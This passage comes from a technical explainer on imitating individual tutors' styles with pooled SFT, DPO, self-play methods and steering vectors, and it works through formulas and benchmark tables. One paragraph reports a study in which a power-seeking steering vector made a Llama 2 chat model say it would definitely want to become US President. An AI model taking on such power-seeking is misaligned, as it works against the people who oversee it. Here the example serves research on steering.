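After three short turns, a perfectly fitted pooled model would write long turns 21% of the time, compared with 20% for a terse tutor, so there is almost no contrast in length left between them. The training dialogues of Lee and colleagues average just under 12 tutor turns, so a model could reach this point about a quarter of the way through a lesson.

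Real tutors overlap more than these two groups, and a real model infers less from the evidence. Still, as the pooled model improves, its reply increasingly represents only the tutors who might have written the same earlier turns. The contrast remains strongest for habits that those turns haven't revealed, such as how the tutor reacts to a first wrong answer.

A developer could rewrite the tutor's earlier turns in a neutral style, ask the pooled model for a reply, and attach that reply to the original context. This hides the tutor's style from the model, but any mistakes in the rewriting carry over into the dispreferred reply.

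### Counting tutors or counting turns

The proportions were also based on the assumption that all tutors had taught equally often, but in Lee and colleagues' data, some tutors contribute far more dialogues than others.

Suppose the 12 expansive tutors have 40 dialogues each and the 9 terse ones have 120 each, which gives about the real total. Expansive tutors then make up 57% of the tutors but account for only 31% of the dialogues, so the most common style is expansive if we count tutors and terse if we count dialogues. Counting turns would give nearly the same result as counting dialogues, because the dialogues in the real data have similar numbers of turns.

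As written, Lee and colleagues' SFT loss averages over the turns in each dialogue, then over each tutor's dialogues, then over tutors, so each tutor counts equally. Standard training code that samples turns at random weights every turn equally instead. To match the formula, it would have to give less weight to each turn from a busier tutor.

Each choice answers a reasonable question. Equal weight per tutor describes the average member of staff, while equal weight per turn describes what a student is most likely to meet. For isolating one person's style, equal weight per tutor seems better, because otherwise a busy tutor is compared largely with a copy of the same tutor. If a tutor's share of the pool is $w$, then

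$$\text{tutor} - \text{pool average} = (1-w)\,(\text{tutor} - \text{average of the others}).$$

With equal weight per tutor, $w$ is 1/21 and the pairs keep 95% of a tutor's difference from the other tutors. With equal weight per turn, a tutor with 300 of the roughly 1,560 dialogues would have a $w$ of 0.19, and the pairs would keep only 81%. But equal weight per tutor gives tutors with few dialogues as much weight as the others, even though the model has less evidence from which to learn their habits.

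### Fine-tuning on human meetings and debates

So far we have assumed that the pooled model fits its data perfectly, so that every difference comes from the speakers in the pool. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) checked how closely a real fine-tuned model resembles the people behind its data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 1,450 extracts from business meetings, government committees and debates. For each of 300 test conversations, the model received a summary, details of the participants and the previous 30 turns, then wrote the next 30 turns, one at a time, for all the participants. A judge, o4-mini, marked both the model's turns and the people's real ones for ten kinds of awkward behaviour.

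| Average number per 30 turns | People | GPT-4.1, prompted only | GPT-4.1 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Redundant information | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Unclear intent | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Evasive answers | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Off-topic remarks | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Interruptions | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| All ten behaviours | 5.54 | 3.04 | 8.57 |

SFT made the model more like people on most of the behaviours, including evasive answers, which the prompted model never gave. But it also made repetition about five times as common as in human turns, and redundancy about six times as common. Those two behaviours made up 72% of everything the judge marked in the fine-tuned model's turns, compared with 20% in the human turns. In one simulated business meeting, five turns in a row only expressed agreement, starting with "Exactly" and ending with "Okay".

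Unfamiliar material explains only part of this. The model repeated itself most in academic meetings, which were not in its training data, scoring 9.00 against 0.57 for people. It also repeated itself too often in all four sources it had trained on, though only slightly in one set of debates. Kamoi and colleagues tried penalising words from the last five turns, which helped but didn't solve the problem.

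The judge's counts of repetition agreed fairly well with those of five human annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.61. The correlation for redundancy was only 0.19, so the redundancy result is less certain. The annotators checked the individual behaviours in human and prompted conversations, but not in conversations from the fine-tuned model.

The overall ratings did not reveal the problem. On scales from 1 to 10, the judge gave the fine-tuned model 5.3 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness, and gave people 5.2 and 5.7. A developer who looked only at these scores would have concluded that the model represented the average speaker very well.

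Repetition may be less of a problem in preference pairs than it was in these simulations. In a simulated meeting, the model's repeated phrases enter the context and make further repetition more likely, whereas in a pair the model adds only one turn to a real conversation. But if the model still repeats itself more than people do, nearly every tutor will differ from it in this way, and a model trained on the pairs will learn to repeat itself less, whichever tutor it is supposed to resemble.

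### Base models as mixtures of personas

The model that SFT starts from may matter as much as the loss. Kang and colleagues argue that a base model is already a mixture of speakers, because it learned to predict text by a vast number of authors. Assistant training works against this mixture, since developers want one consistent voice.

They tested the argument on seven pairs of models, each a base model and its assistant version. The models wrote the next human turn in five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of chats with AI systems, and two sets of task-oriented dialogues. For each context a model wrote eight continuations. These are the Reddit results for Llama 3.1 8B:

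| Measure | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human replies overall (MAUVE, maximum 1) | 0.965 | 0.695 |
| Effective number of different replies out of 8 (Vendi score) | 6.39 | 4.76 |
| Perplexity on human replies | 13.2 | 23.2 |
| Perplexity on the model's own replies | 19.3 | 6.9 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, per token. A model that matched human speakers would assign their replies about the same perplexity as its own. The assistant assigns much lower perplexity to its own replies, a sign that it writes within a narrow range. The base model assigns slightly higher perplexity to its own replies than to people's.

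In a travel-planning task, assistant models also put too much into one turn. Each simulated traveller had a private list of wishes, and assistant models expressed an average of 2.8 to 6.6 of them per turn, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. For example, when asked how they were, a real participant just said they were fine, while an assistant model went straight on to outdoor seating and COVID precautions.

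The base models' advantage was less consistent in task-oriented dialogue, which is closer to tutoring. In dialogues about bookings and tourist information in Cambridge, the Llama base model's similarity score was only 0.617, though still above the assistant's 0.353. In two of the Qwen pairs, the assistant scored higher than the base model, at 0.750 against 0.713 and 0.717 against 0.710. Base models also sometimes stray from the task. To address this, Kang and colleagues have a base model write several candidates and an assistant model choose one without editing it. This raised similarity to 0.866 with one base model as the writer, but the score was only 0.403 with another.

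Kang and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on pooled human dialogue, but their results are relevant to the pooled model that Lee and colleagues built from the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. SFT on about 1,560 dialogues had to replace the assistant's single voice with the voices of 21 tutors. Any of the assistant's voice that remained would appear in the dispreferred replies as if it were the average tutor's.

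Head-to-head comparisons are a poor way to detect this. Kang and colleagues discuss an earlier Turing test in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. A model can win such comparisons by always giving the most typical human reply, because real people sometimes say unusual things. Such a model would reproduce the most common reply well but poorly represent the mixture of replies that people give.

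### When a pooled model is a fair stand-in

The differences in the example of the 21 tutors cancel out, which suggests a practical test. This test compares how often a countable feature, such as questions, emojis, repeated phrases or answers given away, appears in the tutors' utterances and in the pooled model's replies to the same contexts, using the same weights for both. If the rates match, some tutors will be above the model and others below it, and the model represents the average tutor on that feature. If nearly all the tutors fall on the same side, the model overuses or underuses the feature compared with the average tutor.

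The test needs no additional human replies, because Kamoi and colleagues show that one recorded continuation per context gives an unbiased estimate of how often people do something when the comparison is between averages over the whole dataset. The model also has to match the spread of human behavior, since a model that always wrote medium-length turns could have the right average length without resembling any real speaker.

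A pooled model can represent the average speaker on some features but not others. The meetings experiment suggests that repetition is the feature where this is most doubtful. The best place to look for the average tutor is early in a lesson, when the context has revealed little about who is teaching. Later in the lesson, comparing a tutor with the model increasingly means comparing them with similar tutors.

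In the pair about ½ × 3, the pooled model gave the answer away by writing "A is 3/2". If the tutors in the data give answers away about as often as the model does, the reply fairly represents the mix of tutors, and this tutor's refusal to do so is a matter of style. If almost none of them do, the pair only corrects a mistake by the model.

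## What a model learns from human-versus-model pairs

When a pooled model approximates the average tutor well, a developer can pair its replies with one tutor's utterances and hope that the trained model will behave like that tutor. Beta determines whether the DPO target matches the tutor's behavior or exaggerates it, and this effect is simple to calculate.

### The optimum of the DPO loss

Fix one dialogue context $x$. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a reply $y$ turns up as the preferred half of a pair, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ the probability that it turns up as the dispreferred half. Pan, Cai and colleagues prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the loss is lowest when

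$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

They get there by differentiating the loss. Comparing two replies at a time gives the same answer with less algebra:

1. Take any two replies $a$ and $b$. Pairs in which $a$ beats $b$ occur with frequency $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs in which $b$ beats $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$.
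2. The loss treats $\sigma(\text{margin})$ as a prediction of how often $a$ wins. It is lowest when the prediction matches the real frequency, so the best margin is the logarithm of the odds:
$$\beta\Delta(a) - \beta\Delta(b) = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}.$$
3. Setting $\beta\Delta(y)$ to $\log\big(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)\big)$ plus a constant satisfies this for every two replies at once.
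4. Dividing by beta, writing out the two log-probabilities in $\Delta(y)$ and exponentiating gives the formula.

The result assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent given the context, because the first step multiplies their probabilities. It also assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any distribution, and training that reaches the minimum. It doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model.

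Source-labelled pairs meet the independence condition better than judged pairs, because the pooled model writes its reply without seeing the tutor's. When a judge picks the better of two replies, the chosen and rejected replies depend on each other. A developer who samples several model replies and keeps the one closest in length to the tutor's also breaks the condition.

In the formula, $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ takes the place of the reward. With source labels, it measures how much more probable a reply is from the tutor than from the model, so it scores authorship, not quality. If the dispreferred replies come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When beta is 1, the two cancel and the optimum is $\pi_w$, the tutor's distribution.

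### One speaker's emojis

Suppose one tutor uses an emoji in 30% of turns, the pool of tutors uses one in 10%, and their turns are otherwise alike. Suppose also that the pooled model matches the pool exactly and serves as both the reference model and the source of the dispreferred replies.

The odds of an emoji are 0.3/0.7 for the tutor and 0.1/0.9 for the pool, so the tutor's are 3.86 times as high. The optimum multiplies the pool's odds by $3.86^{1/\beta}$. At beta 1 this gives a probability of 30%, the tutor's own rate. At beta 0.5 it gives odds of 1.65, or 62%, and at beta 0.1 the model puts an emoji in almost every turn. The table adds three other tutors.

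| Tutor's real rate | Optimum at beta 2 | Beta 1 | Beta 0.5 | Beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 30% | 62% | over 99.99% |
| 12% | 11% | 12% | 14% | 46% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 7% | 5% | 2% | under 0.01% |

A beta above 1 leaves the model between the pool and the tutor. A beta below 1 exaggerates the tutor's difference from the pool, whether the tutor is above or below it. The tutor at 12% is the worrying case. Its difference from the pool is only two emojis in 100 turns, which could easily be chance, but at beta 0.1 the optimum increases that difference to 36.

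Pan and colleagues also show that the optimum minimises a sum of three distances, which explains the exaggeration:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_l) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The loss pulls the model towards the preferred replies, pushes it away from the dispreferred ones and penalizes distance from the reference model. When the dispreferred replies have the same distribution as the reference model's, the last two terms combine into $-(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. If $\beta$ is below 1, the model can still lower the loss by moving away from the reference model, even after it matches the preferred replies.

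Setting beta to 1 is a complete safeguard only if the dispreferred replies follow the reference model's distribution. Top-p sampling can break this match. If it stops the pooled model from ever writing "Fab", the word appears only in preferred replies. The loss then keeps falling as "Fab" becomes more probable, even for a tutor who says it once in ten turns.

### Pairs from one speaker and from many

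The formula also shows whose behaviour a set of pairs teaches. If all the pairs come from one tutor, $\pi_w$ is that tutor's distribution. It is the mixture of all 21 tutors' distributions if the pairs come from 21 tutors and neither the context nor the training set-up identifies the speaker. A perfectly fitted pooled model already produces this mixture, so every ratio is 1 and the optimum is the reference model itself, whatever the value of beta.

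A real pooled model leaves some signal, but the signal consists of its mistakes, and a low beta overcorrects them. If the model repeats itself in 10% of turns and every tutor does so in 5%, the last row of the table applies. At beta 0.1, the optimal model almost never repeats itself, so it does so less often than any of the tutors.

Even with pairs from a single tutor, the ratios move towards 1 late in a lesson, when the earlier turns already show the tutor's habits.

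### Why real training misses the optimum

In recorded dialogue, each context has one tutor utterance, which is always the preferred response. That single pair doesn't determine how probable the utterance should be. *Rethinking DPO* points out that if the dispreferred reply has a probability of 0, a probability of 0.1 for the preferred reply minimises the loss just as well as a probability of 1. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a DPO-trained model can satisfy a guarantee on how well it has learned the reward and still end up arbitrarily far from the reference model.

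A model can learn to use a feature at a rate such as 30% only because the same weights handle every context. An emoji in one context's preferred reply pushes the weights toward emojis, and an emoji in another context's dispreferred reply pushes them away. This balancing works well for features that recur often, such as emojis, but poorly for a phrase that a tutor used twice.

Training also usually stops before the optimum. At the optimum, the emoji contributes $\log 3.86$, or 1.35, to the margin at any beta. To get there, the log-odds must change by 1.35 at beta 1 and by 13.5 at beta 0.1. A model trained at beta 0.1 therefore passes the tutor's real rate of 30% about a tenth of the way to its optimum, and its final rate depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. A developer could count emojis and questions and measure turn lengths at several points during training, then keep the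 version closest to the tutor, although different features may match at different points.

More data would not remove the exaggeration. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates two sources of error in a trained model's diversity. Error from limited data, limited capacity and imperfect optimisation can shrink as these improve. Error from the objective remains even with unlimited data, because the optimum can differ from the distribution of human replies. The emoji example at beta 0.1 has the second kind of error, so more recordings would bring the model closer to 99.99%.

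Limited parameters cause a different problem. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the theory behind DPO assumes a model can set the probability of every reply in every context separately, but a real model has far fewer parameters than this would require. DPO therefore fits the closest reward function the model can express, and comparisons that occur more often in the data have more influence on which function is closest.

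Their smallest example has three replies, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model with one adjustable number $\theta$. The model gives the replies probabilities in the proportions $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so they are equally likely at the start, when $\theta$ is zero. If nearly all the pairs compare the first reply with the third, DPO raises $\theta$ to make the first more probable than the third. This makes the second reply, the best of the three, less probable. At $\theta = 0.1$ the average reward has dropped from 1 to 0.97, although every label was consistent with the true rewards.

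A steering vector has only a few thousand numbers to adjust, so it is much more likely than a full set of weights to be unable to fit all the preferences in the data. If the directions that add emojis also make replies longer, the vector can't copy a tutor who writes short replies with emojis. Which habit it gets right depends on which kind of comparison is more frequent. Gopalan and colleagues propose adding auxiliary variables to the loss to absorb what the model can't express, and this method did better than DPO on held-out human preferences.

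Capacity is also one suspected cause of likelihood displacement, in which the preferred reply's probability falls during training. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews the proposed explanations, which include the initial SFT model and pairs whose two replies are very similar. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) reports that 99.63% of the preferred replies that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A developer who wants the model to learn a tutor's wording can therefore check the log-probabilities of that tutor's utterances after one pass, because later passes probably won't reverse a fall.

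### Does the dispreferred reply matter?

Pan and colleagues tested the effects of the chosen and rejected replies in a pair separately. A reward model ranked five replies to each prompt from best to worst. They then ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT, using different pairings of these replies. They used 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, and scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length.

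| Preferred reply | Dispreferred reply | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | None | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

Changing the preferred reply moved the score by 5.7 points on the first dataset and 10.7 on the second, while changing the dispreferred reply moved it by 1.7 and 2.9. The researchers found no consistent trend across their benchmarks when they varied the dispreferred reply, though on UltraFeedback the AlpacaEval score rose at every step as that reply got worse. The formula could explain why the effect is small. If two sources of bad replies differ mainly in kinds of reply that the preferred side hardly ever contains, the ratio is much the same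 for the kinds it contains more often.

This finding doesn't carry over to imitating one speaker. Suppose the developer keeps the pooled model as the reference but takes the dispreferred replies from a general assistant that uses emojis in half its turns. The tutor's odds of using an emoji are now lower than the assistant's, and at beta 1 the optimal model uses an emoji in 4.5% of turns. That is less than half the rate of other tutors, even though this tutor uses emojis three times as often as they do. The preferred replies are the same in both cases, so the error comes entirely from the dispreferred replies.

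### Fresh replies and supervised fine-tuning

The calculations so far assumed that the dispreferred replies stay fixed during training. Pan and colleagues also analyse a simplified online version, in which the preferred replies stay fixed and the current model writes new dispreferred ones as it changes. For small values of beta, the gradient, which determines each change to the weights, is approximately

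$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right).$$

This is SFT on the preferred replies with a mild penalty for leaving the reference model. The dispreferred replies drop out because a model's probabilities always sum to one:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0.$$

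Lowering the probability of a representative sample of the model's own replies has no effect on average, since the model can't make everything it writes less probable at once. The same cancellation occurs at the first step of ordinary DPO when the dispreferred replies come from the reference model, because the model being trained is still identical to it. That first step is then, on average, a scaled-down SFT step on the tutor's utterances. DPO starts to differ from SFT later, as the model changes and the stored replies no longer represent what it writes.

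Fresh replies also prevent most of the exaggeration. When the model starts to overuse emojis, they appear more often on the dispreferred side, so training stops pushing the model to add more. Replacing $\pi_l$ with the model's own distribution and solving the formula again gives an equilibrium of 27% at beta 0.1, close to the tutor's 30%.

In the experiment, online DPO and further SFT on the same best replies gave similar results. Their respective AlpacaEval scores were 19.0 and 18.7 on Open Assistant 2, and 37.6 and 35.8 on UltraFeedback. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods never differed by more than a point. A developer who has one tutor's utterances should therefore compare any DPO result with plain SFT on those utterances, which requires no second reply.

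Adding some of the model's own replies to an otherwise fixed dataset helped more when the preferred replies were good. When the model's replies made up 10% of the data, the AlpacaEval score on UltraFeedback rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good preferred replies and from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, lies between fixed and fully fresh replies. It starts from an SFT model and the data used for its SFT, and works in rounds:

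1. The current model writes a reply to each prompt.
2. The recorded reply becomes the preferred half of a pair and the model's reply the dispreferred half.
3. A copy of the model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, with the current model as the reference.
4. The trained copy becomes the current model for the next round.

The researchers describe this as a game between two versions of one model. The new version learns to distinguish recorded replies from the old version's. It then replaces the old version and generates replies that are hard to distinguish from the recorded ones. A later survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), classifies the method as adversarial imitation.

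Chen, Deng and colleagues proved that if the model already matches the distribution of recorded replies, it minimises the loss and has no reason to change. If it doesn't match, there is some value of beta for which it isn't the minimum. They also derived what one round does when training reaches the exact optimum:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

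This is the formula of Pan and colleagues with the model from round $t$ as both the reference and the source of the dispreferred replies. It means that each round multiplies the error in the log-odds by $1 - 1/\beta$. For the tutor who uses emojis in 30% of turns, a model that starts at the pool's rate would go through these stages:

| Beta | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
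| 2 | 10% | 18% | 23% | 27% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 62% | 10% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 10% | over 99.99% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The first theorem identifies the point where the process can stop changing, but whether it gets there depends on beta, which must be above 0.5 for the error to shrink. Chen, Deng and colleagues used 0.1 in every round but the last, where they raised it to 5. With exact training, the model would have overshot that point by more in each of those earlier rounds. They used a very low learning rate and went through the pairs only twice per round, so each round probably stopped long before overshooting.

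Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, found related behaviour in preference training where a model's outputs feed back into its later data and reference model. If the updates are too aggressive, the process can oscillate indefinitely or collapse onto a few replies. They analysed judged comparisons between sampled replies, and the oscillation arose when the preferences formed a cycle, so their theorems don't apply directly to pairs in which the human reply is fixed.

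SPIN's benchmark results were good for their time. Four rounds raised the six-test average of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, from 58.14 to 63.16, with gains of 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points. Most of the improvement came from grade-school maths, which rose from 26.76 to 38.97, and a truthfulness test, which rose from 43.73 to 54.90. Giving the starting model another pass of SFT on the full dataset instead lowered its average to 57.23. A version of Zephyr trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 averaged 61.31.

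The preferred replies, which the paper calls human, came from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues generated through OpenAI's API. In one example, the prompt is a question about how commuters in Southampton travel. The preferred reply begins with a disclaimer that it lacks current data, while Zephyr's reply contains made-up exact percentages for cars, buses, bikes and walking. After one round of SPIN, Zephyr's reply has a disclaimer too. SPIN had trained a small model to answer more like a larger one, which probably explains much of the gain in truthfulness. The experiment shows that SPIN can improve a model more than repeated SFT on the same replies, but it isn't evidence about learning from human-written replies.

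### Instability and two remedies

Later tests found that SPIN's results can get worse after a few rounds. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran five rounds on the base version of Mistral 7B in *SPACE*, which proposes a replacement method of the same name. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds on Zephyr in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, which proposes T-SPIN as a replacement. The table gives averages over ten tests, but the two papers used different tests, so only rows for the same model are comparable.

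| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

Both papers attribute the problem to the shrinking difference between the two replies. If the model's reply is identical to the recorded one, the margin is zero whatever the weights are, so the pair gives no training signal and any model is optimal for it. However, a model can match the recorded distribution while its replies still differ from the recorded ones in nearly every pair, and the average loss then has a definite minimum at the current model. In a finite dataset, the remaining differences between the two sides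 are due to chance, but training can fit them as if they were meaningful. Another possible cause is overshooting from a low beta.

SPACE scores each reply separately instead of scoring the difference between them. With one model reply for each recorded reply, its loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\Delta(y)\big) + \log\sigma\big(-\Delta(y')\big)\right],$$

where $y$ is the recorded reply and $y'$ the model's. The first term raises the recorded reply's probability and the second lowers the model's reply, so training can't improve the loss by letting both fall together. In SPIN's first round on Mistral, the recorded replies did lose probability relative to the reference model, and the margin grew only because the model's own replies lost more. Under SPACE, the recorded replies gained.

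Wang, Chen and colleagues prove that this loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the recorded replies, and that a model that reaches this point stays there. This is partly because the loss has no adjustable beta. Its scale is fixed at the value corresponding to beta 1, where the emoji example neither overshoots nor falls short. Generating three replies per prompt instead of one raised the first-round average from 50.18 to 51.25, but by the third round both versions scored 51.83, and the extra replies had more than doubled the training time.

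T-SPIN adds a third reply, written by the original model before the first round. The model is trained to favor the recorded reply over the current model's reply and, with a tenth of the weight, the current model's reply over the original model's. The second comparison still provides a training signal when the first no longer provides one. Without the second comparison, the final average fell from 43.47 to 41.79.

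T-SPIN also drops the reference model and compares log-probabilities directly. Wang, Sun and colleagues made this change because, in nearly half of SPIN's pairs, the recorded reply had the higher reward but the lower probability. T-SPIN trained on 50,000 examples beat SFT trained on all 200,000, which scored 42.01. But two of the ten tests, grade-school maths and instruction following, accounted for almost 90% of T-SPIN's gain over the original Zephyr.

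Removing the reference model makes T-SPIN less suited to copying a speaker. In the two-reply comparison, its main term is lowest when a reply's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{data}}/\pi_t$. Once the model matches the speaker, this ratio is 1 for every reply, so the term is lowest when a greeting the speaker uses daily is as probable as one the speaker used once. The weaker second comparison doesn't generally restore the right rates. SPACE would keep them, which makes it the better candidate for learning how often one tutor uses emojis or withholds an answer. Its published tests can't confirm this, because the T-SPIN and SPACE papers both took their recorded replies from the same UltraChat data as SPIN.

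## One shared steering direction for 21 tutors

Lee and colleagues did train on real tutors' words, and they changed far less of the model than SPIN or SPACE. They froze the fine-tuned model and learned a single steering vector for all 21 tutors, plus one number per tutor that sets how strongly to apply it. In their 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the vector has 4,096 entries, so training adjusts 4,117 numbers, of which only 21 differ between tutors.

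### From chat logs to pairs

The dialogues come from Eedi, an online maths platform. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), which uses the same collection, describes middle-school students working on multiple-choice questions while trained tutors guide them by text chat. Lee and colleagues split each tutor's dialogues into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Every tutor in the test set also appears in training, so the results concern new conversations with familiar tutors. Each tutor has only about ten test dialogues on average.

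They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three passes with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This pooled model then wrote the dispreferred reply for each tutor turn.

It isn't clear which dialogues Lee and colleagues used to train the vector. They write that they learned the vector and the strengths on the validation set, but also that they chose their settings by tracking the validation loss. Training on the validation dialogues would avoid replies that the pooled model had memorised. But each tutor would then have contributed only about nine dialogues, and the reported validation loss of 0.543 would not measure performance on unseen data.

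### The vector and the strengths

For tutor $i$, the method adds $\delta_i v$ to the model's last-layer activations at every token, where $v$ is the shared vector and $\delta_i$ is the steering strength for that tutor. Training minimises the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$, comparing the steered model with the unsteered model.

Only the product $\delta_i v$ affects the model, so doubling the vector and halving every strength would change nothing. To settle the scale, Lee and colleagues learn an unrestricted number $u_i$ for each tutor and set

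$$\delta_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\frac{1}{21}\sum_{m=1}^{21} e^{u_m}}.$$

The strengths then average exactly 1, and the exponential keeps them all positive. When the model writes replies, a global strength $\alpha$ scales the intervention to $\alpha\,\delta_i v$. Training corresponds to $\alpha = 1$.

Unlike the SFT loss as written, the training code gives tutors with more dialogues more influence on the shared vector, because it averages the loss over the turns of each dialogue and then over dialogues.

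A loss of 0.543 improves on the 0.693 of a vector that does nothing. If every pair had the same margin, it would be 0.33, or a 58% chance of picking the tutor's utterance over the model's.

### How this differs from bidirectional steering

The method builds on that of Cao and colleagues, whose random sign flips appear in their loss as a factor $d$, either +1 or −1:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(d\beta\,[\Delta_{dv}(r_T) - \Delta_{dv}(r_O)]\big)\right].$$

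Here $r_T$ is the target reply, $r_O$ is the opposite one, and $\Delta_{dv}(y)$ is the log-probability of $y$ with $dv$ added minus its log-probability without it. The vector is trained to work in both directions, so adding it encourages the target behavior and subtracting it encourages the opposite. With a vector for power-seeking, Cao and colleagues asked a Llama 2 chat model whether it would want to become President of the United States. At a multiplier of +2 the model said it definitely would, and at −2 it emphatically declined. On a scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4 rated the model's answers to such questions 2.38 for power-seeking at +1, 1.67 without the vector and 1.2 at −1.

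Lee and colleagues drop the random sign, so they never train $-v$, and no tutor can have a negative strength. Restoring the sign flip alone would not help much, because each pair contrasts a tutor with the pooled model, not with another tutor. Allowing negative strengths would help, since a warm tutor and a brisk one could then be on opposite sides of the pooled model.

Cao and colleagues added their vector at layer 15 of 32 and started it at zero, while Lee and colleagues add theirs at layer 32 and start it as random noise.

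### Results by stage and strength

Lee and colleagues compared steered and unsteered replies with what the tutor wrote. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of their meaning. For the win rate, Prometheus, a model built to judge other models, received the dialogue and the tutor's real utterance and chose the reply closer to that utterance in tutoring style and language.

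| Stage of the dialogue | Turns | ROUGE-L, unsteered to steered | Cosine similarity, unsteered to steered | Win rate of steered replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 326 | 0.285 to 0.206 | 0.392 to 0.321 | 57.1% |
| Middle 80% | 1,971 | 0.165 to 0.157 | 0.385 to 0.426 | 58.7% |
| Last 10% | 326 | 0.157 to 0.121 | 0.330 to 0.349 | 56.4% |

The middle stage matters most because it contains the hints, explanations and corrections. There, steering moved the replies closer to the tutors' in meaning but slightly reduced the overlap in words. With almost 2,000 turns, a win rate of 58.7% is unlikely to be due to chance.

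In the first stage, which is often just a greeting, steering made the replies less like the tutor's on both measures, wording and meaning. Lee and colleagues suggest that greetings are generic and the vector exaggerates the tutor's style in them, and they propose a lower global strength for such turns. But the judge still chose the steered replies as closer in style 57.1% of the time, so its choices may reflect something other than style.

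Length is one candidate, since replies get longer at full strength ($\alpha = 1$). The figures for the three stages combine to give the overall figures at $\alpha = 1$, so they all come from the setting with longer replies. The overall results at other strengths are as follows.

| Global strength $\alpha$ | ROUGE-L | Win rate over the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.179 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.181 | 53.6% |
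| 0.5 | 0.187 | 53.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.176 | 56.2% |
| 1 | 0.159 | 58.2% |

The win rate rises with steering strength, even where word overlap falls. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between style and wording. A judge that prefers longer replies could produce the same pattern. Comparing only steered and unsteered replies of similar length would help separate the two explanations. At half strength, the win rate for steered replies is less than four points above chance.

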